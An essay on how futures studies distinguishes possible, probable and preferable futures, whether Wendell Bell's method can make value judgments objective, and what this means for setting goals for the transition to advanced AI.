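# How futures studies judges which futures are preferable, and whether its methods can set goals for advanced AI

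## What futures studies means by a preferable future

Futures studies is the academic study of what could, what is likely to and what ought to happen to societies, usually over years or decades. It developed after the Second World War from military forecasting, economic planning, sociology and the peace movement. People in the field write "futures" in the plural because they hold that several futures are open at any moment and that present choices help decide which one happens. The Yale sociologist Wendell Bell, who wrote a two-volume foundational text for the field, said its purposes are to "discover or invent, examine or evaluate, and propose possible ...". Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller (2015) use this definition to identify the field in *Quality Criteria for Scientific Futures Research*.

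A preferable future is one that somebody judges better than its alternatives by some standard of value, stated or unstated. Futurists have disagreed since the 1960s about who should judge and by what standard.

### Three questions about one decision

Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, points first to papers from 1974 and 1981 by Roy Amara as sources for the division into possible, probable and preferable futures. Amara was a president of the Institute for the Future, an American research organisation. He also named three premises of the field, which Voros (2001) restates in *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios*: the future is not predetermined, nobody can predict it, and people's present choices can influence it. If those choices had no influence, judging which future is better would have no practical use.

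*Creativity, Skepticism, and Visioning the Future* describes how Bell used to tell people who asked about his work that they were futurists too, because they thought about futures when they cooked a meal, picked a college for a daughter, voted or bought a house. For example, a couple with two children may be buying a house because they must leave their flat within a year.

For a couple deciding where to live, the possible futures include renting a larger flat, buying a terraced house near work, moving to a village near the grandparents, or emigrating. A good list adds an option that neither of them had thought of. To judge which futures are probable, they can ask, for each option, how long the journey to work will take, what the mortgage will cost in five years and whether the village school will stay open. They can use evidence to answer these questions and later see whether they were right.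 They may agree on every figure and still disagree about which future is preferable, because one cares most about being near the grandparents and the other about not spending an hour a day on the journey to work. A more accurate train timetable will not settle that disagreement, but facts can still undermine a reason for preferring one future. If the couple favour the village because the children can play in the lane, and then learn that lorries use it, they lose that reason.

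Voros draws the classes of future as a cone that widens from the present, with a continuation of today at its core and futures that most people would call preposterous at its edge. Preferable futures can lie anywhere inside the cone rather than in a ring of their own, because one person may want today to continue while another wants something that others find absurd. The labels also change with time. In 1961 a Moon landing was President Kennedy's preferred future, but nobody yet knew how to achieve it. People then developed the knowledge and landed on the Moon in 1969.

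Voros describes preferable futures in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the primer they are futures that we "want to" happen, and he calls them largely emotional. In *The Futures Cone* they are futures that "should" or "ought to" happen. A company director, for example, may want a monopoly while admitting that it ought not to exist. A survey can show what people want, but not whether it ought to happen. Bell's claim that this second question can be answered objectively has divided the field.

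### Forecasts, exploratory scenarios and normative scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. The encyclopedia article *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity* quotes Erich Jantsch's 1967 definition of a forecast as a probabilistic statement with a relatively high level of confidence. A scenario describes a future, or the steps that lead to one, and does not need a probability. Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who brought the term "scenario" into the field in the 1960s, wanted scenarios to draw attention to causes and to the moments when someone could still decide differently.

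An exploratory scenario describes a future that could happen, whether or not it is desirable. A normative scenario describes a future that its makers chose because they think it desirable, or a path to that future. For the couple, "our mortgage will probably cost a tenth more by 2031" is a forecast. A story in which the town's main employer closes is an exploratory scenario, and it is useful because it may show that one of the houses would ruin them financially. A normative scenario would describe their life in the village in 2032 and how the new job and the sale of the car would lead there.

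Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a specific target. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, match these needs to predictive, explorative and normative thinking. The typology is practical, but its normative branch takes the target as given and deals with how to reach it. A team could therefore do excellent work on how to reach a bad future. Backcasting, the best-known technique for working back from a desired future to the present, does not by itself prevent this.

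These categories also overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity* notes that studies are now never wholly extrapolative or wholly normative, since hope and fear enter any thinking about the future. A public forecast can change the outcome it predicts, even when the forecaster meant only to describe it. If a county announces that a village school will probably close, families may stop moving to the village, and the school may then close because it has too few pupils.

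Kuusi and colleagues combine the classes in what they call a futures map. The map places each picture of the future by its date and its desirability, and scenarios are the paths across it. To decide how high to aim, they suggest multiplying the desirability of a future by the probability of reaching it, or better, by its "accessibility", since reaching it depends on what people do. Suppose the couple rate the village at 9 out of 10 and give themselves a 30 per cent chance of managing the move, against 6 out of 10 and 80 per cent for the terraced house. The products are 2.7 and 4.8, so by this method they should aim for the terraced house. A very desirable future can indeed be a poor guide to action if it is out of reach, but the calculation needs a scale on which 9 is one and a half times as good as 6. It also counts every failure as worth zero, although a failed move to the village might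 leave the family far worse off than a failed bid for a house in town. And it doesn't settle whose ratings to use. Kuusi and colleagues say that a rough sorting into easy, difficult and impossible is often more reasonable.

### How the field came to study desirable futures

In the early 1960s, the best-known work on the future tried to predict it. In 1964, Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon of the RAND Corporation, which did research for the American military, presented what they regarded as a general theory of prediction. It centered on the Delphi method, in which researchers sent experts repeated questionnaires about whether and when developments would occur, showed them the majority view, and invited them to revise their answers. A quarter of the experts thought nuclear war highly probable. Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, observes that convergence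 of opinion was then treated as accuracy.

Fred Polak, a Dutch sociologist, spent years in hiding as a Jew during the German occupation. Elise Boulding, a sociologist and peace researcher who translated his book *The Image of the Future*, recalls in *Futurology and the Imaging Capacity of the West* (1970) that he came out of hiding determined to show that people could still dream. He had published the book in Dutch in the 1950s for a Europe that the war had left paralysed. Polak argued that from classical Greece to the rise of parliamentary democracy, positive images of the future came before the great social transformations and helped to cause them. History can support this bold thesis only so far, because a change already under way may also make people hopeful. Kuusi and colleagues, writing about organisations that adopt a shared vision (a description of a desired future meant to guide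 action), say that evidence for the expected effect is still missing.

In France, the political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel ran a project called Futuribles, a contraction of the French for "possible futures". It had gathered 83 essays by 1965. In *Futuribles*, de Jouvenel (1965) held that there can be no science of the future, but that there are rigorous ways of thinking about it. According to Andersson, the Ford Foundation paid for the project as a liberal alternative to the Marxist-influenced planning then spreading in newly independent countries, and did not renew the grant when it ran out in 1967.

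In *The Need for Social Invention*, the journalist Robert Jungk (1967) told an American discussion circle that many groups studied probable and possible futures but very few studied desirable ones, and that nearly all the important work belonged to governments, armies and large firms. This complaint gave the normative branch of futures studies its programme. Robert Hutchins, who chaired the centre where they met, asked whether the desirable future was really open to the same scientific investigation as the probable one. Jungk said no, but added that people who care about desirable futures should still use scientific tools, as an astronomer with good eyes still uses a telescope. The chemist Linus Pauling thought the methods of science could help to answer what the desirable future is. W. H. Ferry, another member of the circle, doubted it. He said that science and technology could not create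 understanding between black and white Americans, and that many of the large decisions about the future lay outside their reach.

That September, Jungk's organisation Mankind 2000, founded in 1965 according to the World Futures Studies Federation, coordinated the first international conference of futures researchers, in Oslo. Attendance was less global than the organisation's name suggested. *Mankind, A. D. 2000* (1968), a report on the meeting, counts 60 participants, including 49 from the United States and Western and Northern Europe (Britain included) and six from socialist countries. The World Futures Studies Federation grew out of these meetings and was founded at UNESCO in Paris in 1973. Masini (2005) recalls that de Jouvenel was its first president.

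Bell's *Foundations of Futures Studies* followed in 1997. He wanted to give the field a body of knowledge that universities could teach, and he used the second volume to argue that people can test value judgments objectively. In a profile of Bell, Tony Stevenson reports that Bell knew this claim contradicted the dominant academic view. Stevenson also reports that critics such as Sohail Inayatullah thought Bell left the assumptions of political and social life unchallenged.

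### Why a wish needs a method

Anyone can state a wish for the future, but a method should also show the grounds for it. De Jouvenel argued in *The Art of Conjecture* that if the grounds of opinions about what will happen stay obscure, we can only decide between those opinions by waiting to see what happens. Opinions about which future is preferable are harder to judge, because even waiting does not settle them. Suppose the couple move to the village and live there contentedly for ten years. They learn that the village was good, but not whether it was better than the life they would have had in town, and by then they may have become people who like villages. If experience cannot be relied on to correct a judgment afterwards, its grounds have to be open to inspection beforehand.

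The couple will live with their own mistake, but a futurist hopes that strangers will act on a vision. Bell concluded that futurists have a special obligation not to lead those people into something futile or harmful. Jungk worried about power, and conceded that even a civilian research body might become "an intellectual elite imposing its image of the future on the people". But he had also found that most people answer in clichés when asked directly what future they want, because nobody has asked them before. A method that does more than collect clichés therefore has to help people form a judgment as well as record it, which gives whoever runs the method some influence over the answer.

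### Advanced AI and the case for a target

Advanced AI means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, including systems that far exceed them. As of December 2026, AI systems do not match people across all such work, but they are close in parts of it. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Methods for making AI systems pursue what people intend, and for noticing when they do not, remain imperfect. The transition to advanced AI is the period in which societies adopt such systems and adapt to them, and much of it may happen during the working lives of people who now hold office.

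Much writing about the transition to advanced AI lists disasters to avoid, such as human extinction, a seizure of power by AI systems or by the few people who control them, and the spread of new weapons to many people. In Voros's scheme, these belong to the shadow class of futures that ought not to happen. A great advantage of such a list is that people who disagree about the good life can agree that they do not want to die. Some researchers nevertheless want a target, a statement of what the transition should achieve that is precise enough to favour some actions over others. "AI should benefit everyone" is too vague to be a target, because almost any plan fits it.

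Part of their case is that a list of disasters provides no way to rank the futures that avoid all of them, which might include both a free and prosperous world and a stagnant one under permanent surveillance. The list also gives no guidance when protection against one disaster makes another more likely, as when a government takes tight control of AI to keep weapons from terrorists and so makes tyranny easier. Jungk saw the same gap in the peace movement and said its image of peace was not much more than an absence of war. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a goal for the transition that he calls viatopia, a condition of society from which a near-best future is within reach.

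Jungk himself raised the opposite worry, that totalitarian movements had also had visions of a desirable society, and the results were nightmares. He proposed that many groups keep producing many models of a better world. That guards against a single imposed vision, but at some point somebody still has to choose what to build, and with AI the choice may be hard to undo.

### Four questions to put to any method

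Whether the methods of futures studies can help with such a choice depends on how they fare against four questions.

1. Are the value premises stated? The couple can argue usefully once one of them has said "I put the grandparents first". A plan for AI that aims at "progress" may put economic growth ahead of political freedom without anyone having said so.

2. Can people who disagree change the result? An invitation to comment is not enough if the answer would have come out the same whatever they said.

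3. Does the result rank options that are actually available? A picture of a perfect world gives no help to a minister who must choose this year between two imperfect laws.

4. Does it name a next step and a sign of failure? The couple might decide to rent in the village for six months, and to give the plan up if the journey to work regularly takes more than an hour. A target for advanced AI needs the same two things, and the sign of failure has to come early enough for people to change course.

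## Can a judgment about a better future be objective?

Wendell Bell believed that a judgment about a better future can be objective, because anybody can test the reasons behind it. Stevenson (2024) reports that Bell expected to win over the academics who disagreed, and to do so faster than Galileo won over the Catholic Church. He was confident because he had seen the method work and had taught it to others. Bell also thought objective judgments were needed in practice, because people from different cultures have to settle their conflicts without force, which is hard if each side regards the other's values as mere feelings.

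His case comes down to five claims:

1. Nobody can prove a claim about the world beyond all possible doubt, but it is reasonable to believe a claim that has survived serious attempts to refute it.
2. The same standard applies to claims about the future.
3. People who make a value judgment can give reasons for it, and those reasons include factual claims.
4. Other people can test the factual claims. If the reasons fail, the judgment is unjustified. If they pass, it is justified for the time being.
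5. People can therefore accept or reject value judgments objectively, including judgments about preferable futures.

### Reasonable beliefs that may be false

Bell took his standard for reasonable belief from critical realism, a theory of knowledge he recommended to all of futures studies. Critical realists hold that the world exists independently of what anyone thinks about it, and that people can know it, though never with certainty. In Bell's view, the positivists of the early twentieth century had been too sure of what science had established. Their postpositivist critics had usefully corrected them, but the extreme ones had given up on truth altogether. Bell thought the extreme position refutes itself, because the claim that no generalisation is true is itself a generalisation.

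Peter Bishop, who ran a futures studies degree programme near Houston, explained the central distinction in his review of Bell's first volume for the newsletter Actuarial Futures (1998). A person can be justified in holding a belief that later turns out to be false. Suppose a county planner uses birth records and building permits to forecast that a village school will have 30 pupils in 2031, and then a new factory brings another 50 children to the village. The planner was justified in making the forecast even though it turned out to be wrong.

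Bell holds that futurists may provisionally accept an assertion as true only after it has survived serious attempts to refute it, both logically and empirically. In high school he believed in extrasensory perception, but he gave the belief up after running hundreds of experiments and finding no sign of it in himself or anyone else. He complained to Stevenson that many scientists do not know how to test a proposition in a way that could refute it. The worst example he gave was the American managers in Vietnam who trusted inflated counts of enemy dead because they never doubted their own figures.

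Bell saw little philosophical difference between justifying a belief about the present and justifying one about the future. Nobody can observe 2031, but a belief about it can rest on birth records that anyone can check now. Shala (2018), however, concludes in *Foresight and Social Epistemology* that, by the criteria of the main schools in the philosophy of science, neither observation nor pure reasoning can justify assumptions about the future. Her conclusion is a weaker objection to Bell than it may seem, because he claimed only that some beliefs about the future are more reasonable than others.

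To apply the standard to values, Bell had to show that value judgments depend on claims that people can test. *Values, Education and the Future* (Bell, 2025), a 1992 paper translated into Arabic by Fatma Gargouri, argues that most of them depend on forecasts. If an act is good because of its results, judging it requires some view of what those results will be. Even blame for a past act is often meant to affect the future, as when a parent scolds a child and adds that it must not happen again. This account suits people who judge acts by their consequences better than people who think that breaking a promise is wrong whatever follows. Still, people who propose a future for a whole society nearly always make claims about consequences, so their proposals usually contain something to test.

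### Why commitment and effective means are not enough

Bell describes three models for justifying a value judgment, one of which is consistency with a prior commitment. Someone committed to free speech can ask whether that commitment covers shouting in a crowded place, criticising the government, or marching peacefully against an employer. People who share the commitment can argue about these cases rationally, with evidence on both sides. A political party's vision for 2040 would fail this test of consistency if the party were committed to equal opportunity but planned to reserve the good schools for families who can pay.

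Another way to make a value judgment objective is to show that an action is a means to an end. For example, if you do not want to die of lung cancer, you should stop smoking. Once a person accepts that end, whether to smoke becomes a factual question about whether smoking causes cancer and whether quitting lowers the risk. In *Science and Human Values* (1960), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel calls such statements instrumental judgments of value. To say that action M is good for reaching goal G is to say that M will probably bring about G, or that G will probably not come about without M. Scientists can test either claim because neither contains a moral term.

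Bell finds both models insufficient because neither can show that Martin Luther King's goals were better than Hitler's. Hitler was committed to conquest and to the extermination of six million people, while King was committed to equal access to public services and to securing the rights of millions of Americans. Each could have acted consistently with his commitment and chosen effective means to his end, so on these two models the choice between their goals is arbitrary.

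Bell also considered whether we could derive ends from biology and social life. People everywhere have similar bodies and needs, and he thought that group life requires certain values, such as honesty and trust. He called this knowledge a step towards justification, but too general to decide particular cases. A practice can also last for centuries and do great harm. He cited a 1990 estimate that 90 to 100 million women then living in Africa had undergone genital cutting, carried out without anaesthetic, and he did not accept a culture's approval as an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes an argument that biology instead casts doubt on moral knowledge. If human morals are adaptations that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, they may have nothing to do with moral truth.

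### Lee's five tests

Bell prefers a model that the philosopher Keekok Lee calls epistemic implication, set out in *A New Basis for Moral Philosophy* (1985). Under this model, a person who says that something ought to happen must give other people evidence, and they may accept or reject the judgment by examining it. The evidence supports the judgment without logically proving it, just as fresh footprints in the snow are good evidence that somebody has walked past, although it is logically possible that nobody has. Bell likens the procedure to Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers keep a theory only as long as it withstands their attempts to refute it.

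The evidence has to pass five tests. Suppose someone says that women ought to obey men and gives a reason.

- Seriousness: the speaker must offer the reason in earnest, as something that could support the judgment. "Because it is Tuesday" fails.
- Referential relevance: the reason must concern the people or things that the judgment is about. "Because lionesses obey lions" fails, whether or not lionesses do.
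- Causal relevance: whatever the reason describes must make a difference to the matter in question. "Because women have longer hair" is about women, but hair makes no difference to who should take decisions.
- Causal independence: the reason must rest on something other than the judgment itself or the speaker's attitude. "Because I cannot bear it when women contradict me" fails, since Bell does not accept a report of the speaker's state of mind as evidence.
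- Empirical truth: the reason must be true, as far as anyone can establish.

In Bell's example, a male chauvinist says that women ought to obey men because women are less intelligent. The reason is serious, since the man means it and researchers can test it. It is also about women and men, as it should be, and is more than a report of his feelings. But it is false, since researchers who compare men's and women's intelligence test results do not find that women are less intelligent. Bell concludes that the chauvinist must withdraw his claim and that women should not obey men.

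That leaves causal relevance, where the example is puzzling. In Gargouri's translation, the reason is not causally relevant, but the explanation given is that a less intelligent person must obviously obey a more intelligent one. If that rule were correct, the reason would be relevant. Whatever Bell intended, the rule is a value judgment that he does not test.

An example shows how the tests apply to a judgment about the future. Suppose a county council says that by 2035 it ought to teach all its pupils in large town schools, because pupils learn more in them. This reason is serious and concerns the right schools. To check its causal relevance, the council has to find out whether size itself helps, or whether large schools do better only because richer families live near them. Causal independence is a further problem if the council has spent years moving its best teachers to the towns, because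 it would then be citing a result of its own policy as grounds for that policy. The rule against reports of the speaker's feelings does not obviously cover such a case, but it would be worth extending, because planners often help produce the trends they cite. If the reason passes these tests, the council still has to show that it is true and likely to remain true in 2035.

### What remains when a reason fails

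People can keep a judgment after giving up the reason they gave for it. The chauvinist may concede that women are as intelligent as men and say instead that men are stronger, or that families need one head, or that scripture commands it. His critics can test each new reason in turn. If he discards one after another but keeps the conclusion, they have learned that his reasons were never what convinced him. They have not yet shown that his conclusion is wrong, because a person can have a bad reason for a true belief, as when someone believes that Oslo is the capital of Norway because he dreamed it.

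Bell therefore needs another premise to conclude that women should not obey men, because he has shown only that the reason given for obedience fails. He could presume that adults should run their own lives unless there is a good reason against it. Most readers will accept this, but it is also a value judgment, and no intelligence test supports it.

The chauvinist's factual claim is the easiest part of his argument to refute, but rejecting his argument on that basis also makes the equality of women appear to depend on a statistic. If the research had found that women did score slightly lower on average, hardly anyone who now opposes him would decide that women should obey men. They would point out that nobody expects a dull man to obey a clever woman, or even a clever man. Their main objection is to the rule that intelligence confers a right to command.

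### The missing premise

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how they got there. The chauvinist's argument contains such a move, and one can see it by writing out the step that he leaves unsaid:

> Women are less intelligent than men.
> Less intelligent people ought to obey more intelligent people.
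> Therefore women ought to obey men.

The conclusion follows only because the middle line already contains an "ought". Hempel quotes the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who likewise held that a practical conclusion needs "at least one valuation among the premises".

A defender of Lee could say that causal relevance implicitly supplies this valuation, because the middle line is really a causal claim that decisions turn out better when the more intelligent person makes them, which researchers could test. But "better" needs a standard, such as the family's income or happiness, and the defender must also assume that a gain by that standard is worth the loss of a person's freedom. Each causal claim leads to a further end that somebody has to value. If causal relevance means only that the facts bear on some end, then epistemic implication is close to the means-end model, which Bell rejected because it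 gave no way to distinguish King from Hitler.

The tests do better on Hitler than this suggests. He justified persecution with false claims about the character and conspiracies of Jews, and anyone who applied the test of empirical truth would have rejected them. A tyrant with no false beliefs who simply wants his nation to dominate the others is a harder case. Bell can dismiss that desire as a report of a state of mind. But if somebody keeps asking King why it matters that black Americans have the same rights as white ones, he can point to the harm that segregation does, and then to why harm matters, and eventually he will have no further fact to offer. The tests do not distinguish his final premise from the tyrant's.

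Hempel shows that even perfect knowledge would not solve this problem. He imagines an adviser based on the mathematician Laplace's idea of an intelligence that knows every law of nature and the position of everything in the universe. This adviser could tell the county council every consequence of each plan for its schools. The councillors would then have everything an ideal science can provide, but they would still have to decide which set of consequences was best. Even if critical realism succeeded completely, people would still face the same kind of decision.

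He anticipates the reply that science could start from human needs. That approach assumes that satisfying needs is good, which is already a value judgment, and because needs conflict, it also requires detailed rules about which come first. Evolution does not help either, since writers have drawn from it both an ethic of ruthless struggle and an ethic of harmony, and a consistent theory cannot imply both.

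Values also enter a decision, less obviously, through the rule used to choose between plans. Suppose the council must choose between a bold plan, whose outcome everyone would rate at either 100 or 0, and a cautious plan, whose outcome everyone would rate at either 60 or 40. Nobody can estimate the probabilities. Under the maximin rule, the council picks the cautious plan because its worst outcome is better, at 40 rather than 0. Under the maximax rule, it picks the bold plan because its best outcome is better, at 100 rather than 60. Councillors who agree on all the facts and on the value of every outcome can still disagree about which plan to choose, because some are more willing to gamble. Hempel treats the choice of such a rule as a value judgment in its own right. This judgment is especially common in futures studies, where people often have no probabilities to work with.

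The sociologist Martyn Hammersley (2009), in *Why Critical Realism Fails to Justify Critical Social Research*, makes the objection against a different school that also calls itself critical realist, that of the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar and his followers. They claim that social scientists can derive criticism of an institution from facts alone. They argue, for example, that once researchers have established a fact, other people ought to believe it, and that an institution which systematically spreads the opposite belief deserves criticism. Hammersley answers that this argument relies on a value as well as facts, because it assumes that believing what is true is good. He adds that the argument is hard to reconcile with admitting that researchers can be wrong. A researcher's conclusion does not oblige everyone else to believe it, he argues, since they might reasonably conclude that the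 researcher is mad.

Bhaskar's school also argues that if people lack something they need, such as food, then somebody ought to provide it, other things being equal. Hammersley thinks this argument also assumes a value, and one that has exceptions. In a war, for example, people may think it right to cut off supplies to an army that is committing atrocities. Somebody therefore has to judge when other things are equal, and social scientists have no special authority to do so.

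Bell asks for less than Bhaskar, because he wants evidence only to support value judgments, not to entail them. But Hammersley's remarks on competing values apply to Bell too. Several values are relevant in most situations, and people have to decide which should come first in each case. The council's plan affects how much pupils learn, what the schools cost, how long six-year-olds spend on a bus, and whether young families stay in the villages. Each of these may provide a true and relevant reason for or against the plan. Lee's tests apply to one reason at a time, so the council cannot use them to decide how much extra time on the bus a better mark in mathematics is worth. Futurists are no more expert than laypeople at making that judgment.

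### Two replies

Lee knew the objection from Hume and thought it proves too much. Hume argued in the same way against induction, saying that it does not follow logically that the sun will rise tomorrow, however often it has risen before. His doubts about other minds and physical objects have the same source. Most philosophers who cite him against moral knowledge do not share these other doubts. Lee considered this double standard unjustified and traced it to the assumption that one statement can rationally support another only if the second follows logically from the first.

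Lee makes a similar case against G. E. Moore, who argued that nobody can define "good" as, say, pleasure, because it always remains sensible to ask whether pleasure is good. By contrast, nobody can sensibly ask whether a three-sided figure is a triangle. Lee answers that Moore took his model of a definition from geometry. John Stuart Mill, Moore's main target, was proposing a basic standard for ethics, not defining the word "good".

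Lee is right that support can be rational without being proof, but Hempel agrees with her. In the same essay, he says that evidence gives scientific laws only partial support, and he does not hold that against them. He objects to value judgments because people can infer nothing observable from them. If the earth is round, a departing ship should seem to sink below the horizon, and people can check whether it does. But someone who rejected "killing is evil" would expect to see exactly the same events as someone who accepted it. Lee's argument refutes the demand for logical proof, but it doesn't remove this difference between factual hypotheses and value judgments.

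The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the belief that facts and values can be cleanly separated. In *Beyond the Fact/Value Dichotomy* he describes a modern picture in which the universe is an uncaring machine and "values are just feelings". He remarks that this picture flatters those who hold it by letting them regard their ancestors as fools. Hammersley reports that in a later book Putnam points to concepts in which description and evaluation can't be separated. Calling a proposed prison system "cruel", for example, both describes it as making people suffer and condemns it. If futurists removed all such words from their scenarios to be objective, they would leave out much of what readers need to know.

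Hempel is an unexpected further source of support for Putnam. A scientist who accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence may accept something false or reject something true, and how much evidence to require depends on how bad each mistake would be. An engineer who suspects that a dam will fail should warn the valley on weaker evidence than the editor of a scientific journal would want. So Lee's test of empirical truth already contains a value judgment, because somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough.

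Putnam's argument is effective against people who think that values are just feelings and leave nothing to discuss, but it gives Bell less support. Hammersley accepts that facts and values are entangled in concepts like cruelty, but he distinguishes between using values to pick out relevant facts and using them to decide what to do. Two people can agree that a prison is cruel and that its cruelty prevents murders, yet disagree about closing it because they disagree about which matters more.

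### Objective procedure and objective truth

People call a judgment objective in two senses, and Bell's case is much stronger in one of them. A judgment is objective in the procedural sense if people reached it by stated rules and public evidence, so that anyone else could follow the same steps and find a mistake. A judgment that one future is better than another is objective in the sense of truth if it would be correct whatever anyone thought about it. A sound procedure can still produce a wrong judgment, as when a court follows every rule and convicts an innocent person.

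The procedural sense has a long history in the field. Shala recounts that in 1958 Olaf Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, defending the inexact sciences, held that a statement is scientific if anyone can establish it by following an objective test. Her own proposal for foresight takes more account of values and draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who regards science as social knowledge. Shala wants researchers to have rules for criticizing one another's assumptions, including their values. On this view, researchers need not pretend to have no values, as long as others can identify and challenge them.

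Bell's method can meet this standard if its users add one requirement to Lee's five. Whoever offers a reason must also write down the value premise that connects it to the recommendation. The chauvinist would then have to defend the rule that less intelligent people ought to obey more intelligent ones, and his critics could ask whether he would obey a woman more intelligent than he is. If he would not, he has contradicted himself. Consistency with a commitment could not justify an end when Bell considered it alone, but it becomes a useful test once the commitment is written down.

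The method shows which judgments lack the support claimed for them, but it does not rank the ones that pass. "Close the small schools, because pupils learn more in large ones" and "keep the small schools, because villages without them lose their young families" may both rest on reasons that are serious, relevant, independent and true. To choose between them, the council has to put either learning or village life first, and Bell gives no argument that one of these answers is correct whatever people think. His case that such judgments can be objectively true is therefore incomplete. There may still be a correct answer. Hempel denied this for categorical judgments, and Putnam's argument gives some reason to doubt his denial, but neither of them provides a way to find it.

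Hempel's advice for people who must decide anyway is close in spirit to Bell's approach. Hempel says they should settle on "relative ultimates", value judgments that they accept for now without further justification and may reopen later. Scientists treat observation reports the same way, since they have to stop checking somewhere. The council, for example, could put learning first in its plan for the next five years. If councillors then learned that some children were spending three hours a day on the bus, they might well change their minds. This fact would not refute their value judgment, but it could lead them to give it up. Hempel thinks facts often influence values in this way.

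A practising futurist can work like this without deciding whether moral truths exist. Virmajoki argues that philosophers of futures studies should concentrate on the field's methods and concepts, and that abstract debates easily distract them. But a futurist cannot postpone choosing ends, because evidence is relevant only in relation to some end. Bell hoped to find these ends among values that nearly all cultures share, such as honesty and respect for life.

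## Which values a future is judged by

To compare futures, people need value criteria, which are standards such as health or political freedom. Numerical comparisons also need indicators, which are measurable quantities that stand for the criteria, as life expectancy often stands for health. Futurists have looked for criteria in values that all cultures seem to share, in the work of philosophers and survey researchers, in agreement among scholars from different continents, and in basic human needs. People disagree more about a criterion as it becomes more exact. Nearly everyone wants people to have enough to eat, but anyone building a computer model of the world has to decide how many calories are enough, and how much housing or schooling to give up for them.

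### Values that all cultures share

Bell traces shared values to bodily needs and to life in groups. He considers honesty and trust universal because people learn from one another, which works only if they usually speak honestly and trust what they hear. He adds hard work, loyalty, sharing and respect for authority, citing the psychologist Donald Campbell.

Bell explains much of the difference between cultures by separating a value from the way people express it. People show respect for authority by bowing in one place, kneeling in another, and standing up in a third.

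This explanation suits manners better than fairness. Bowing and kneeling can express the same respect. But suppose a village has ten sacks of grain left after a bad harvest. One villager thinks each household should get the same amount, another wants to count children, and a third wants to give more to those who worked longest in the fields. All three want to divide the grain fairly, but their rules can give the same family different amounts.

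Experiments have found differences of this kind. Researchers led by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich had people in 15 small societies play a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money. The other player can accept the split, or refuse it and leave both with nothing. The average offer was 26 per cent of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru and 58 per cent among the Lamalera, who hunt whales in Indonesia. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, players often refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there puts the receiver in debt to the giver. The players may all have cared about fairness, but a planner who knew only that would not know what split to propose.

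Widely held values can also be wrong. Loyalty helps a group survive but can make its members cruel to outsiders. A futurist who surveyed the free citizens of a slave-owning society would have reported broad agreement that slavery was acceptable.

*Foundations of Futures Studies Volume 2* (Bell, 2004) follows a chapter on universal human values with one on the quantity of human life and then one called "What Human Values Ought to be Changed?" That last title makes sense only if people can share a value and be mistaken about it, so Bell needs some standard besides agreement. Universal needs are still a reasonable place to begin, since hardly anyone objects to people having enough food.

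### Values from philosophers and a questionnaire

In 1965 and 1966 the philosophers Kurt Baier and Nicholas Rescher directed a project at the University of Pittsburgh on how technology would affect American values. The Carnegie Corporation and IBM paid for it, according to Fisher and Sosa's (1971) review of the resulting book, *Values and the Future, the Impact of Technological Change on American Values*. Baier and Rescher wanted to make values precise enough to measure, so that planners could consider them openly.

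Baier asked anyone who speaks of a value to state who holds it, how much of it there is, and what criteria they used to appraise it. He held that a thing is valuable to a person if it makes that person's life more worthwhile than it would otherwise have been. A medicine that slows a disease can therefore benefit a patient who is sicker this year than last, because without it the patient would be sicker still. Comparing a life with what it would otherwise have been is also right for judging futures, since they are alternatives to one another, but someone still has to judge which life is more worthwhile.

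Rescher came closer to proposing a way to measure values. If people really hold a value, they will give up some money, time, effort or comfort for it, so a researcher could study values much as an economist studies costs and benefits. In his view, a person can invest too much in a value by exaggerating its benefits, or too little by underrating them. But spending shows how strongly people are committed to something, even when the commitment is unsound, as with a compulsive gambler. *Values and the Future*, a review in the American libertarian magazine Reason, criticizes both philosophers for not explaining how to carry out the measurements. Baier and Rescher admitted in their preface that they lacked even the terms for recording people's values, and were "in a worse position with regard to determining the soundness of values".

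The project also used a questionnaire, from which Rescher drew a list of values that would come under stress by 2000. He expected humanitarianism, public service and aesthetic values to grow stronger, and patriotism, self-reliance and property rights to weaken. Someone could accept this whole forecast and still think the changes would be bad.

The researchers came closest to judging futures in a planning game. Olaf Helmer, who had presented the Delphi method two years earlier, describes the game's design in *A Use of Simulation for the Study of Future Values* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1966). According to Reason, two teams of planners divided resources among 20 technological developments, including fusion power, weather control, household robots and drugs that control personality. One team had to maximise gross national product, the total output of the economy, and the other had to enhance human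 freedom. The teams made surprisingly similar choices.

The reviewer thought this happened largely because the players came from places like IBM, RAND and Harvard and shared the same values whatever their instructions were. The list of technologies may also have contributed, because two criteria can lead to different plans only where they conflict, and some items, such as general immunisation, plausibly make people both richer and freer. Other players judged the results while pretending to be people living in 2000. Those who played teenagers, the poor and the old preferred the freer world more often than those who played housewives, middle-class employees and the cultural elite. The players were guests at a conference in 1966, so their choices reflect what they believed about the poor and are little evidence of what the poor wanted.

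A narrow group can also leave values off a list without noticing. In *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000*, Rescher (1967) examined the "Values and Rights" that a commission of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had compiled for policymakers. The list emphasised social values and virtues of ability but omitted aesthetics and the traditional virtues of character. A priest or a musician on the commission might well have objected to these omissions.

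### Values agreed by an international group

The World Order Models Project, which the American law professor Saul Mendlovitz helped start in the late 1960s, brought together scholars from several continents. The Americans at first mainly wanted to prevent war. Participants from poorer countries objected that a world without war could still leave most people poor and powerless. The group eventually adopted four values: peace, economic well-being, social justice and ecological balance. Research teams from different regions then wrote their own accounts of a preferred world for the 1990s and how to reach it.

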